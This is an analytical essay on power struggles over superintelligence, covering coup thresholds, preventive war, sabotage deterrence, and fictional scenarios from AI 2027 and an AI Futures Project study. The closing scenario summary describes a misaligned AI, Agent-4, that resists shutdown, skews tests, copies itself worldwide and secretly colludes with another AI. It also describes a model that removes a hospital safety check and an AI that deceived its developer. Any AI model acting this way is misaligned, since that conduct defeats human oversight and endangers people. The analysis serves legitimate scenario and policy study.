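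Rulers who need only a few supporters tend to buy their loyalty with private rewards such as money and offices, while rulers who need millions do better by providing things that everyone can use, such as roads and safe streets.

AI could make W much smaller. A ruler whose machines do the policing, tax collection and fighting may need nobody's support, and so have no reason to reward it. A rule that every member of a group must approve certain orders would make W as large as the group, at least for those orders. The rule would protect the members for as long as the AI applied it. But W would still be tiny, and the theory gives little reason to expect the members to do much for anyone else.

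### Guards and their enemies

Guards strong enough to defeat a ruler's enemies may also be strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and usually conclude that a serious threat makes coups more likely because the ruler has to strengthen the army. McMahon and Slantchev disagree, because a general who overthrows the ruler must then defeat the ruler's enemies as well.

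In their model, a general of normal competence with m units of resources has probability m/(m + T) of defeating an enemy with T units. Suppose that the general has 4 units and the ruler's own defences have 1, so a coup succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A loyal general gets half of what he would get as ruler, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.1 whether or not it succeeds.

If the outside enemy has 2 units, the general has a two in three chance of defeating it. A coup is worth 0.8 × 0.67 − 0.1, or about 0.43, and loyalty is worth about 0.33, so he rebels. If the enemy has 12 units, his chance of defeating it is only one in four. A coup is worth 0.1 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal.

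McMahon and Slantchev think the danger comes from unequal information. If the general knows that the enemy is weak but the ruler believes it is strong, the ruler may give the general the means for a coup just when he has most reason to attempt one. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that guards can also betray a ruler by standing aside during an uprising. He argues that rulers fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the ruler.

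An aligned machine would have no reason of its own to do either, so the ruler would have to worry about the people who can change the machine's instructions. Unequal information would still be a problem. If only one member of a ruling group can ask the best system how dangerous a foreign rival is, that member can exaggerate the danger to get emergency powers, or learn before the others that the danger has passed.

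A group held together by fear of an enemy may also fall apart when the enemy is gone. According to Boix and Svolik, Stalin's associates regained some independence during the Second World War, and he began a series of attacks on them immediately after the war ended.

### When is it worth striking?

A simple model can illustrate the choice facing someone who shares control of a superintelligence. Suppose that a member holds a share s of a prize worth V, which stands for everything that control brings. A member who strikes gets the whole prize with probability p. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, and the member forfeits the share and also suffers a loss L, such as prison or death. Striking is worth pV − (1 − p)L and staying is worth sV, so staying is at least as good when

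s ≥ p − (1 − p)L/V.

With ten equal members, s is 0.1. If L equals V, the condition becomes 0.1 ≥ 2p − 1, and a member gains by striking only if p is above 0.55. With two equal members the threshold is 0.75, because each already has half the prize. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

| Equal members | L = 0 | L = V | L = 3V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
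| 20 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

In a group of ten or more, the penalty for a failed plot matters more than the exact number of members. If the group only expels failed plotters, the penalty L is 0, and any of ten members should try a plot with more than a one-in-ten chance of success. A larger group is not necessarily less stable, because a plotter has more people to defeat, so the chance of success p probably falls.

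Exclusive access to the best system raises p. Suppose a member with such access would succeed 90 per cent of the time if nobody noticed the plot. Without monitoring, p is then 0.9, far above the threshold of 0.55. If the others have a chance q of discovering the plot in time to stop it, p falls to 0.9(1 − q), which is below 0.55 once q exceeds about 39 per cent. Mutual monitoring can therefore deter plots without catching all of them, though it would have to catch about 89 per cent if a failed plotter lost only their share.

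Members may also plot together. Six of the ten could expel the other four and raise their own shares from a tenth to a sixth. Because this gain is small, they should act only if they are at least 94 per cent sure of success, assuming L equals V. They might well be that sure if a majority could change the AI's instructions. After the expulsion, some of the six could plot against the others in the same way.

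The model leaves out the fear of being struck first. Suppose that a member who waits has a 20 per cent chance of being struck, that victims lose as much as failed plotters, and that striking now removes this danger. With ten members and L equal to V, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.1V − 0.2V, or −0.12V, and the threshold for striking falls from 0.55 to 0.44. A member with a 50 per cent chance of success would now strike, but only out of fear. If the others know this, they have more reason to strike too.

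Boix and Svolik describe a similar case in the Politburo, the body that made the Soviet Union's main political decisions. In 1957 several members suspected that Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to eliminate them politically, so they tried and failed to unseat him.

The model also assumes that a tenth of the prize is worth only a tenth as much as all of it. If the prize is the wealth of a planet, most people would hardly notice the difference between having a tenth and having it all. A member who valued a tenth at 90 per cent of the whole would have to be 95 per cent sure before striking. This is a good reason to hope that a group would hold together, but it applies better to wealth than to power, since two members who want opposite laws cannot both have their way.

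The model also leaves out trust. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels usually last because leaders and commanders who fought together can believe each other's promises. Executives from rival companies and officials who had joined them a few weeks earlier would have no such history.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional group of this kind in detail. In the "slowdown" ending, the company OpenBrain discovers that its best AI has been deceiving it, shuts that system down and builds a safer one whose written reasoning people can follow. To protect OpenBrain's lead over China, the President uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to close the projects of its five leading American rivals and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. The heads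 of those companies cooperate in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

Control passes to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It adopts these rules:

- The full committee must approve any change to the model specification.
- An order that the committee has formally approved outranks an order from any project leader, and a project leader's order outranks those of other people in the project.
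- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the models, except those of consumers, who cannot use the most powerful ones.

Some of these people already fantasise about taking over the world. They tell themselves that the President may make the AIs loyal to him personally, so they "have to act before he does". A President could likewise tell himself that he has to act before an unelected chief executive takes control of the AIs.

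Nobody turns on the others. Some of those who could are not ruthless enough. Others worry that their allies will lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AIs will betray them. Plotters would also have to deceive the alignment researchers who are trying to save their lives, and an AI's secret loyalty would be hard to hide while people can read its reasoning. In the model above, most of these worries lower p. The committee's rules lower it further, because if a member asks the best system for help with a plot, the others can read the request. The most ambitious members decide to wait for a better opportunity.

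That opportunity might come as the AIs improve. By April 2028 the committee has a superintelligence called Safer-4, and AIs have written most of the tests and arguments that are supposed to show it is safe. Members could still read the logs, but would probably need AI assistants to understand them. Monitoring that caught plots in November might no longer catch them, and a successful plotter would gain much more.

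Members support different candidates in the 2028 presidential election, but the logs prevent any of them from secretly asking the AI for campaign advice. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might otherwise go to the press. The public benefits less from this arrangement. In May the project releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with instructions to improve public feeling about AI, and nobody tells the public about the instructions.

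The Vice President runs for president and tells voters that experts oversee the AIs. His opponent wants Congress to control them, but he replies that Congress is too slow. He wins easily after a treaty with China. By 2029 poverty is disappearing, and even the richest tycoons still rank below the few people who control the AIs. Around 2030 the AIs' plan for a bloodless coup succeeds and brings elections to China. Countries then join a world government that the United States obviously controls, and people begin to settle the solar system.

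The main story leaves open who rules. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the committee could not hold this power and leave democracy alone indefinitely, because people would eventually demand the power back. The committee would then have to surrender it or subvert democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members.

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider two outcomes plausible. If the committee split, neither side could use the AIs alone, and Congress might gain real influence. But the AIs might also offer ambitious members a plan to take control that was almost certain to succeed, and then even a terrible penalty would deter nobody. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the decisive struggle would most likely have taken place in 2028, perhaps without outsiders noticing. The treaty with China, agreed that July, would have removed one of the main reasons for the members to cooperate.

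According to its introduction, *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but people pretending to have a superintelligence may behave differently from people who have one. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend the committee. They call the slowdown ending their best guess at how people might muddle through if they are lucky and virtuous people win the power struggles, and they admit that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. In July 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

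### A president among equals

The President is one member of the committee, but he also commands the armed forces and can dismiss many of its other officials. If the committee has five officials, including him, and five executives, the officials might all vote with him, and he would need only one more vote for a majority. He could not change the specification this way, because that takes everyone's approval. Other decisions may not need a vote. In February 2028, for example, the President consults the committee about China and then chooses the strategy himself.

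Formal equality among rulers can mean little, as it did in Stalin's Politburo. Boix and Svolik report that its rules hardly changed after the purges of 1936–38, but Stalin now made the main decisions with a handful of favourites, who often met late at night and kept no records. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health was declining and he was often away from Moscow, the other members met without him about 40 times a year, with regular procedures and agendas. Their ability to run the Politburo properly in his absence supports the view that his power had kept it from working as an institution.

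A president whose soldiers were still human and willing to obey him could do something similar by having the executives arrested. The executives would then depend on the courts, or on soldiers refusing the order. Absent members cannot approve changes to the specification, so it would stay as it was unless the president could fill their seats with his own people. This makes the rule for appointing members as important as the rule for voting.

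The president's order might fail if robots that obeyed the committee had replaced the soldiers. But Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that hastily trained military AIs might obey any order from a president that wasn't flagrantly illegal. The committee's members would then have an equal say over the specification but little else. Even that equal say would be secure only if the military AIs also refused to help him change their successors' goals.

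The President in the story has a further reason to strike in 2028, because his Vice President is running to succeed him. If he loses his committee seat when he leaves office, he will soon have no share to lose. With ten members and L equal to V, this lowers his threshold for striking only from 0.55 to 0.50, but he probably has a better chance of success than anyone else on the committee. He may also fear what investigators with superintelligent help would discover about him after he leaves.

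## Would rival states attack before the lead became decisive?

A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence may be strong enough to act against it this year but not next year. Political scientists call an attack made for that reason preventive. No government has yet had to decide whether to launch one over a superintelligence.

### Why a bargain can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 per period, such as the income of a region. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, and war would cost each 0.1 per period. Fighting is then worth 0.4 per period to each state, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4.

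In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that they have private information about their strength and good reason to lie about it. If each side believes it would win 70 per cent of the time, each demands at least 60 per cent of the prize, and no division can satisfy both. AI makes this worse because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how capable the model inside is.

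Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party cannot be trusted to keep it once its power has grown. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Robert Powell's 2006 work as the standard account of how a shift in power can cause a war even when neither side has secrets.

For example, suppose that both states value each period of the same invented prize at 0.9 times the one before, so that holding the whole prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.5, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 minus costs of 1, or 4. From the next period, its chance of winning falls to 0.1, so fighting will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1, or 0, and the rising state will have no need to give it anything. Even if the rising state hands over the entire prize for this period, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0, or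 1, so the declining state attacks now.

Both states would prefer a lasting bargain. If the rising state gave up 0.45 of the prize in every period, the declining state would get 4.5 and the rising state 5.5, instead of 4 each. But in the next period the rising state could gain 4.5 by breaking its promise, and the declining state would be too weak to punish it.

If the declining state's later chance of winning were 0.45, fighting later would be worth 3.5. Waiting would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5, or 4.15, so peace could hold. The break-even chance is about 0.43. The speed of the decline matters more than its eventual size. If the chance fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight equal steps, the rising state could always offer enough to prevent an attack. If a superintelligence gave its owner the same advantage within a few months, the owner might not be able to offer enough.

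### What nuclear weapons change

The calculation so far leaves out nuclear retaliation. Suppose that an attack has a probability r of leading to a nuclear war, which would mean a loss of 30 for the attacker, three times the value of the whole prize. Attacking is then worth 4 − 30r and waiting is still worth 1, so the declining state attacks only if r is below 10 per cent. It would launch a cyberattack that it thought carried a 5 per cent risk, since that is worth 2.5, but not a missile strike that it thought carried a 20 per cent risk, since that is worth −2. This assumes that the cyberattack would work as well as the missile strike, which is optimistic.

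Nuclear weapons can also make waiting more attractive. If the declining state's missiles could still survive an attack next year, the rising state cannot safely take everything. If the missiles guarantee the declining state 0.4 of the prize per period, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.6, which is more than war would be worth even without the risk of retaliation. A lead of a few months would probably not remove an enemy's ability to retaliate, but the declining state has to decide before anyone can be sure, so its decision depends more on whether it believes its missiles will survive than on whether they actually would.

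### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence, but accepts that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. Supporters of a race need both assumptions, because a country has little reason to rush for an advantage that rivals could soon match, or to fear losing to a rival that does not know what is at stake.

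The same assumptions give China and Russia a reason to attack an American project. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals would otherwise keep pace, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Rivals would then be in the position of the declining state whose chances fall to 0.1 in a single step. They would also have to attack before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war small. They cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

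They consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would not need to. The United States might hide its progress, but construction, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

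Better security could make an attack more likely. It would stop rivals from shrinking the American lead by stealing the research, which may leave force as their only option. Moving all the work to a few guarded sites would also make the project easier to destroy in one attack.

This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that the first superintelligence will be decisive, but a government needs less confidence to race than to attack. Suppose a government puts the chance of a decisive rival lead at q, and otherwise expects its chance of winning a war to stay at 0.5. Waiting is then worth up to 4.6 − 3.6q. An attack with a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war is worth 2.5, so the government attacks only if q is above about 58 per cent. It might start its own AI programme at a much lower q, because research does not carry the same risk. A race could therefore go on for years without an attack, then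 become dangerous as evidence of a decisive lead accumulated.

Katzke and Futerman also dispute the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so a treaty would not need perfect inspections.

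That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back before it held back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected the other to do. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because even the winner risks war, losing control of the system, and losing its own democracy to the few people who command the system. A leader who expects to be one of those people may not count the end of democracy as a loss.

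### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence would expect them to sabotage its project. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the available means as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, if those fail, physical attacks.

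*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that MAIM works by pre-emption, and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur acts when a rival's project looks threatening, without waiting for the rival to strike first. This differs from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement that the name resembles, in which each side could destroy the other in retaliation. The saboteur can also remain anonymous, because the prospect of sabotage may deter a developer who does not know where it will come from.

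Hendrycks and his co-authors offer MAIM as both a prediction and a recommendation. They expect states to threaten one another's projects and want them to do so in an orderly way. Governments would discuss which activities they could not tolerate, agree on a sequence of increasingly serious responses, and let others verify what they were doing. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals could stop them only with a major attack. The aim is to gain some years to negotiate a more stable arrangement.

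Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides the prediction into three claims about a race led by the United States. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten gives 39 per cent. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, although he accepts that China is less likely to attack if it expects America to fight back.

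### Can rivals see the danger, and agree on what it is?

A government cannot respond to progress it does not know about. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that governments cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Critics of MAIM therefore worry that a government might attack too early because of faulty intelligence reports, or too late because of a sudden breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger exists in any race to superintelligence, and that inspections would reduce it.

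Their reply shows that MAIM did not create the problem, but the threat of sabotage still depends on solving it. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American research closely, because American laboratories probably cannot keep it out. He is less sure that China would understand the consequences in time to react, since many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

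Governments also need to know roughly what would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose as the trigger an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without human researchers. Delaney notes that this line is blurred, since a country could add computing power and automate research gradually, without any single step big enough to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI agents already do much of the engineering work in AI development.

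Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have said that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but even the people inside a laboratory might disagree about when their AI systems stopped needing them.

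A clear line would also be useless if the system became superintelligent before anyone could react. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks fully automated research might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, and governments could draw the line earlier if necessary.

### Would sabotage work, and could it stay limited?

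At present, a determined state could probably do serious damage to an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a few suppliers provide the best chips. Defending against attacks would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on research. But a threat does not necessarily deter anyone just because it is easy to carry out. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed, so it may as well try.

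Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a developer towards safer methods, such as keeping humans involved in the research, if rivals reserved their most serious responses for the riskiest methods. It would also force the developer to spend resources on defence. If the developer refused inspections and kept going despite repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know what it intended. These benefits are smaller than preventing a bid for dominance.

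The threat of attack is much weaker once the superintelligence exists. Attackers could destroy the data centre that trained it but miss a copy of the weights elsewhere. Further attacks on the owner's chips and electricity could slow it down, but the superintelligence could help the owner defend those sites and plan a response. Delaney adds that developers might move earlier stages of the work to hardened underground sites or spread training across many locations.

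Such protection might also make the remaining options more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions escalates from cyberattacks to hired saboteurs, assassinations of researchers, conventional missiles and finally nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across much of the United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before, because China would fear retaliation. AI data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might see an attack on one as an attack on those too.

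Supporters of MAIM see these steps as a way to communicate. A small cyberattack would show the developer that its rival was serious, and leave time for talks before anyone used missiles. But the developer might also conclude that it had to finish before the next attack. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it believed it could neither disrupt the leader nor steal its models.

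The small attacks would remain possible only if developers left their projects somewhat exposed. Delaney says people who favour MAIM might therefore want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity and build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. Weaker security would also help thieves and any insider who wanted to give the model a secret loyalty.

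### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

A state about to take the lead could also try to convince the others that it will not use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this restraint, and examine how the United States might demonstrate it. The United States would keep superintelligence to itself but credibly decide not to threaten its adversaries' existence.

The two main difficulties they identify are that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has since grown enormously rich and powerful, and that the people who make the promise may change their minds or leave office. In the earlier example, the winner gains 4.5 by breaking its promise to share the prize, so the penalty for breaking it has to be at least that large. Most ordinary penalties depend on voters disliking broken promises to foreign enemies, or on other countries still being strong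 enough to retaliate.

Paying a large sum in advance to prove good intentions does not help much either. A peaceful government would pay to avoid being attacked, but an aggressive one would pay too, because it has even more to gain from surviving until it can dominate everyone. Once spent, the money does not affect what either government does later. Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make a later attack impossible or damaging to the attacker.

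| Measure | How it would restrain the leader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Breaking it would damage the leader's reputation | A dominant state may not need a good reputation |
| AI chips kept abroad | The host country could seize or destroy them after an attack | The leader might accept the loss or retake the chips by force |
| AI that refuses to violate other countries' sovereignty | The leader could not use it to plan or carry out an attack | Rivals cannot easily verify this, or rule out a second, secret system |
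| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | The leader could not use them to strike first | Either side might deceive the sensors, and the leader may have other weapons |
| Automatic shutdown of military data centres | A first strike would disable the leader's own systems | A rival might fake the signal that triggers it |

The last two measures need technology that does not exist yet, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything so drastic today. Hosting the chips abroad is more practical, since the United States could keep using them remotely while another country guarded the building. To retake them by force, it would have to attack both the host country and its own main adversary.

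An AI that refused to attack other countries might still invent a civilian technology that its owner later turned into a weapon. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each system refuse to help build a successor that lacked those limits, but this would make mistakes harder to correct, and someone could use the same technique to make much worse rules permanent.

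Patell and Guest also suggest changes that the United States could make with its existing institutions. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. The defence department could stop using a procedure that lets only a handful of legislators know about its most secret programmes. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would have to cover attacks by AI-controlled weapons, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. New rules about AI weapons could alarm rivals, however, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready.

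None of these measures would reassure a government that was certain America would gain a decisive advantage and use it to destroy its enemies. But Patell and Guest argue that a real government would probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether America is about to get it, and whether America would use it in this way. If a rival thought each was 70 per cent likely, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be about 34 per cent, well below the 58 per cent at which the state in the earlier calculation would attack. If the rival were certain of the first two and still thought the third was 70 per cent likely, it would attack, but lowering that estimate to 50 per cent would be enough to prevent this.

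Restraint might also need to last only until rivals caught up, which would make it more practical than a permanent guarantee, but it is most useful while they still have doubts. Hendrycks and Khoja think that American promises would not reassure Russia, for example. Delaney agrees that it is hard to imagine anything America could do in advance that would bind it later, but he thinks America might not want to overthrow the Chinese government even if it could. A conflict would use resources that could produce enormous growth at home, and a few surviving Chinese missiles could still destroy American cities.

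### How likely is a preventive attack?

Analysts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that states would attack, but did not dismiss the danger. They argued that policymakers are likely to regard superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop the other from doing something that looked harmless.

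They think this could change if one country's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Governments have risked nuclear war before to prevent an unfavourable shift in power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's more recent view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a declining state has much less reason to attack. But they warn that mistaken fears of a disarming strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

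These reasons for doubt are strongest while nobody has clear evidence of a decisive lead. Rivals' disbelief makes an attack less likely now, but it also means they may have made no plans and agreed on no limits by the time the evidence arrives. They would then have to decide quickly whether to attack, because their chances of success would fall every month.

It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public words or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues worry that such talk could push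 China into a race it had not planned to enter.

A war might also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Delaney expects that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American AI data centres would seem much less extreme.

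## What if several powers command superintelligences?

If no government stops its rivals' projects in time, several powers might end up with superintelligences that obey them. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that disaster would then be "frighteningly likely" but not inevitable, and he asked readers to convince him that he was wrong.

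### Herd's argument

Herd assumes that the first systems will follow orders. He writes that people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone's. An AI that follows instructions also seems easier to build than one with good values of its own, and its controllers can correct it if something goes wrong.

The first people to control a superintelligence could use it for a "pivotal act", an action that stops anyone else from building one. Herd at first thought they probably wouldn't. If AI progress were fairly slow, their system would have to sabotage other projects by hacking and then watch the whole world for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

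More and more people would then command AIs that could improve themselves without human help. Any of these people could order an AI to hide, build factories that make more factories, become more intelligent and develop weapons that nobody else could counter. Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which the first to attack probably wins. He thinks the most cruel player is the most likely to attack first, because better people would hesitate to give such an order.

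After readers responded, Herd changed his mind about the pivotal act. He now thought the danger was so obvious that the first groups with such an AI would probably try to stop everyone else, even at great risk. He also thought a handful of governments might coexist for a time, as the nine nuclear powers have, but not indefinitely.

A calculation shows why he cares about the number of holders. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, the chance that at least one attacks within ten years is about 40 per cent with five holders and more than 99.9 per cent with 100.

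### Does the first attacker win?

One reader saw a contradiction in the argument. If the first attacker can defeat everyone and prevent new rivals, a pivotal act can't be very difficult, but if the act is too difficult, the attacker can't keep what it has won. Herd replied that an act might be achievable but very bloody, so decent controllers would put it off until somebody worse carried it out. His argument then depends on the character of the people in charge as well as on the technology.

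It also depends on whether an attacker can outgrow everyone else in secret. Another reader objected that defenders can grow exponentially too. Suppose a hidden attacker starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources and doubles its own every month. If the defenders double theirs once a year, the attacker catches up in about 11 months. If they double theirs every two months, it takes about 20 months. If they also double theirs every month, the attacker never catches up.

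The risk of discovery also grows with time. If the defenders have a 10 per cent chance of finding the attacker each month, the attacker has a 31 per cent chance of staying hidden for 11 months and a 12 per cent chance of staying hidden for 20.

Herd answered that defenders would grow more slowly by choice, because better people would be reluctant to turn the Earth, or even the Moon, into arms factories. He may be right about peacetime, but defenders would probably be less reluctant once they suspected somebody else had started. A third reader pointed out that early systems would need either a large cluster of chips or extremely precise manufacturing to improve themselves, and neither is easy to hide. Herd conceded that his scenario would have to wait for robots about as capable as human workers, which he expected within ten years.

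Herd argued that physics favours the attacker, because releasing a lot of energy is much easier than building something that can withstand a nuclear weapon. But the attacker's cities could not withstand one either, so the threat of retaliation should deter most governments, though not somebody willing to hide underground or in space and start a new civilisation afterwards. Herd includes the possibility of such an attacker.

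Readers also doubted that the first holders of a superintelligence would try to stop everyone else. Breaking into rivals' computers and damaging their property is illegal, and one reader saw no sign that any laboratory planned to do it. He thought governments were more likely to try, but put the chance that the United States would block every adversary at no more than 80 per cent. Another reader noted that preventing anyone else from taking over the world for the foreseeable future might be much easier than controlling it for ever.

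Some readers were more hopeful about cooperation. One suggested that every controller would have a superhuman adviser, which would warn that a fight for total control would probably end badly and would recommend a cooperative alternative if one existed. Herd was not sure one did, but he agreed that sharing the gains from rapid growth would make the first few holders less eager to strike. They could then work together to prevent anyone else from joining them.

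The argument is therefore strongest if thousands of people could each command a self-improving AI. It is much weaker if the only contenders are a few governments with nuclear weapons, large intelligence services and a good idea of where one another's data centres are.

### Can rivals keep one another in check?

Having several powers with superintelligences might be safer than having one. Suppose three powers have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the world's military strength. If the strongest attacks the second, the third has a good reason to help the victim, since it could be next, and together they would have 60 per cent against the attacker's 40. Others could not combine to stop a power that already had a monopoly, and as one of Herd's readers observed, such concentrations of power have historically been bad for people outside the ruling group.

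But the third power might stay out of the war, or join the attacker in return for a share of the winnings. Coalitions eventually defeated Napoleon and Hitler, but only in long wars that killed millions. A superintelligence might also change the balance of strength faster than the other powers could form a coalition. A balance of power therefore works best when there are only a few holders and none can grow much stronger unnoticed. These are roughly the conditions that Herd thought might allow survival for a time.

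### Three American laboratories and a Chinese rival

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a close race in detail. Its scenario differs from *AI 2027* in two main ways. OpenBrain is only one month ahead of two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists shutdown.

In early 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal OpenBrain's Agent-2. The American companies release powerful models early because they need revenue and investors. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from hospital software, which kills four patients, and the public outcry leads to closer federal oversight. Elaris avoids a faster but less readable form of AI reasoning until it can keep its model honest. This slows the company down, but by the end of the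 summer it has a largely aligned system called Elara-3.

In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which has goals of its own and expects the company to find out. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which secretly allies with DeepCent's AI, later renamed Deep-2, which is also misaligned. In October a whistleblower leaks a warning about Agent-4, and NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Agent-4 makes the results ambiguous, but the President still orders OpenBrain to shut it down, then makes the company sell most of its computing power to Elaris.

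By then Agent-4 has copied itself to computers around the world. In November it publishes its own weights and offers to help dozens of governments that fear American domination. The United States threatens to punish any country that accepts. It also offers to share 15 per cent of its AI computing power among countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres, and agrees to let foreign inspectors into its own. Its closest allies get a vote on the most important decisions, including any that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start to use Agent-4.

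In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of outer space. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get half of space and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 will manage the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies.

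They also design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both this bargain and a public arms control treaty. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and the White House accepts. The other two AIs tell their governments only about the treaty.

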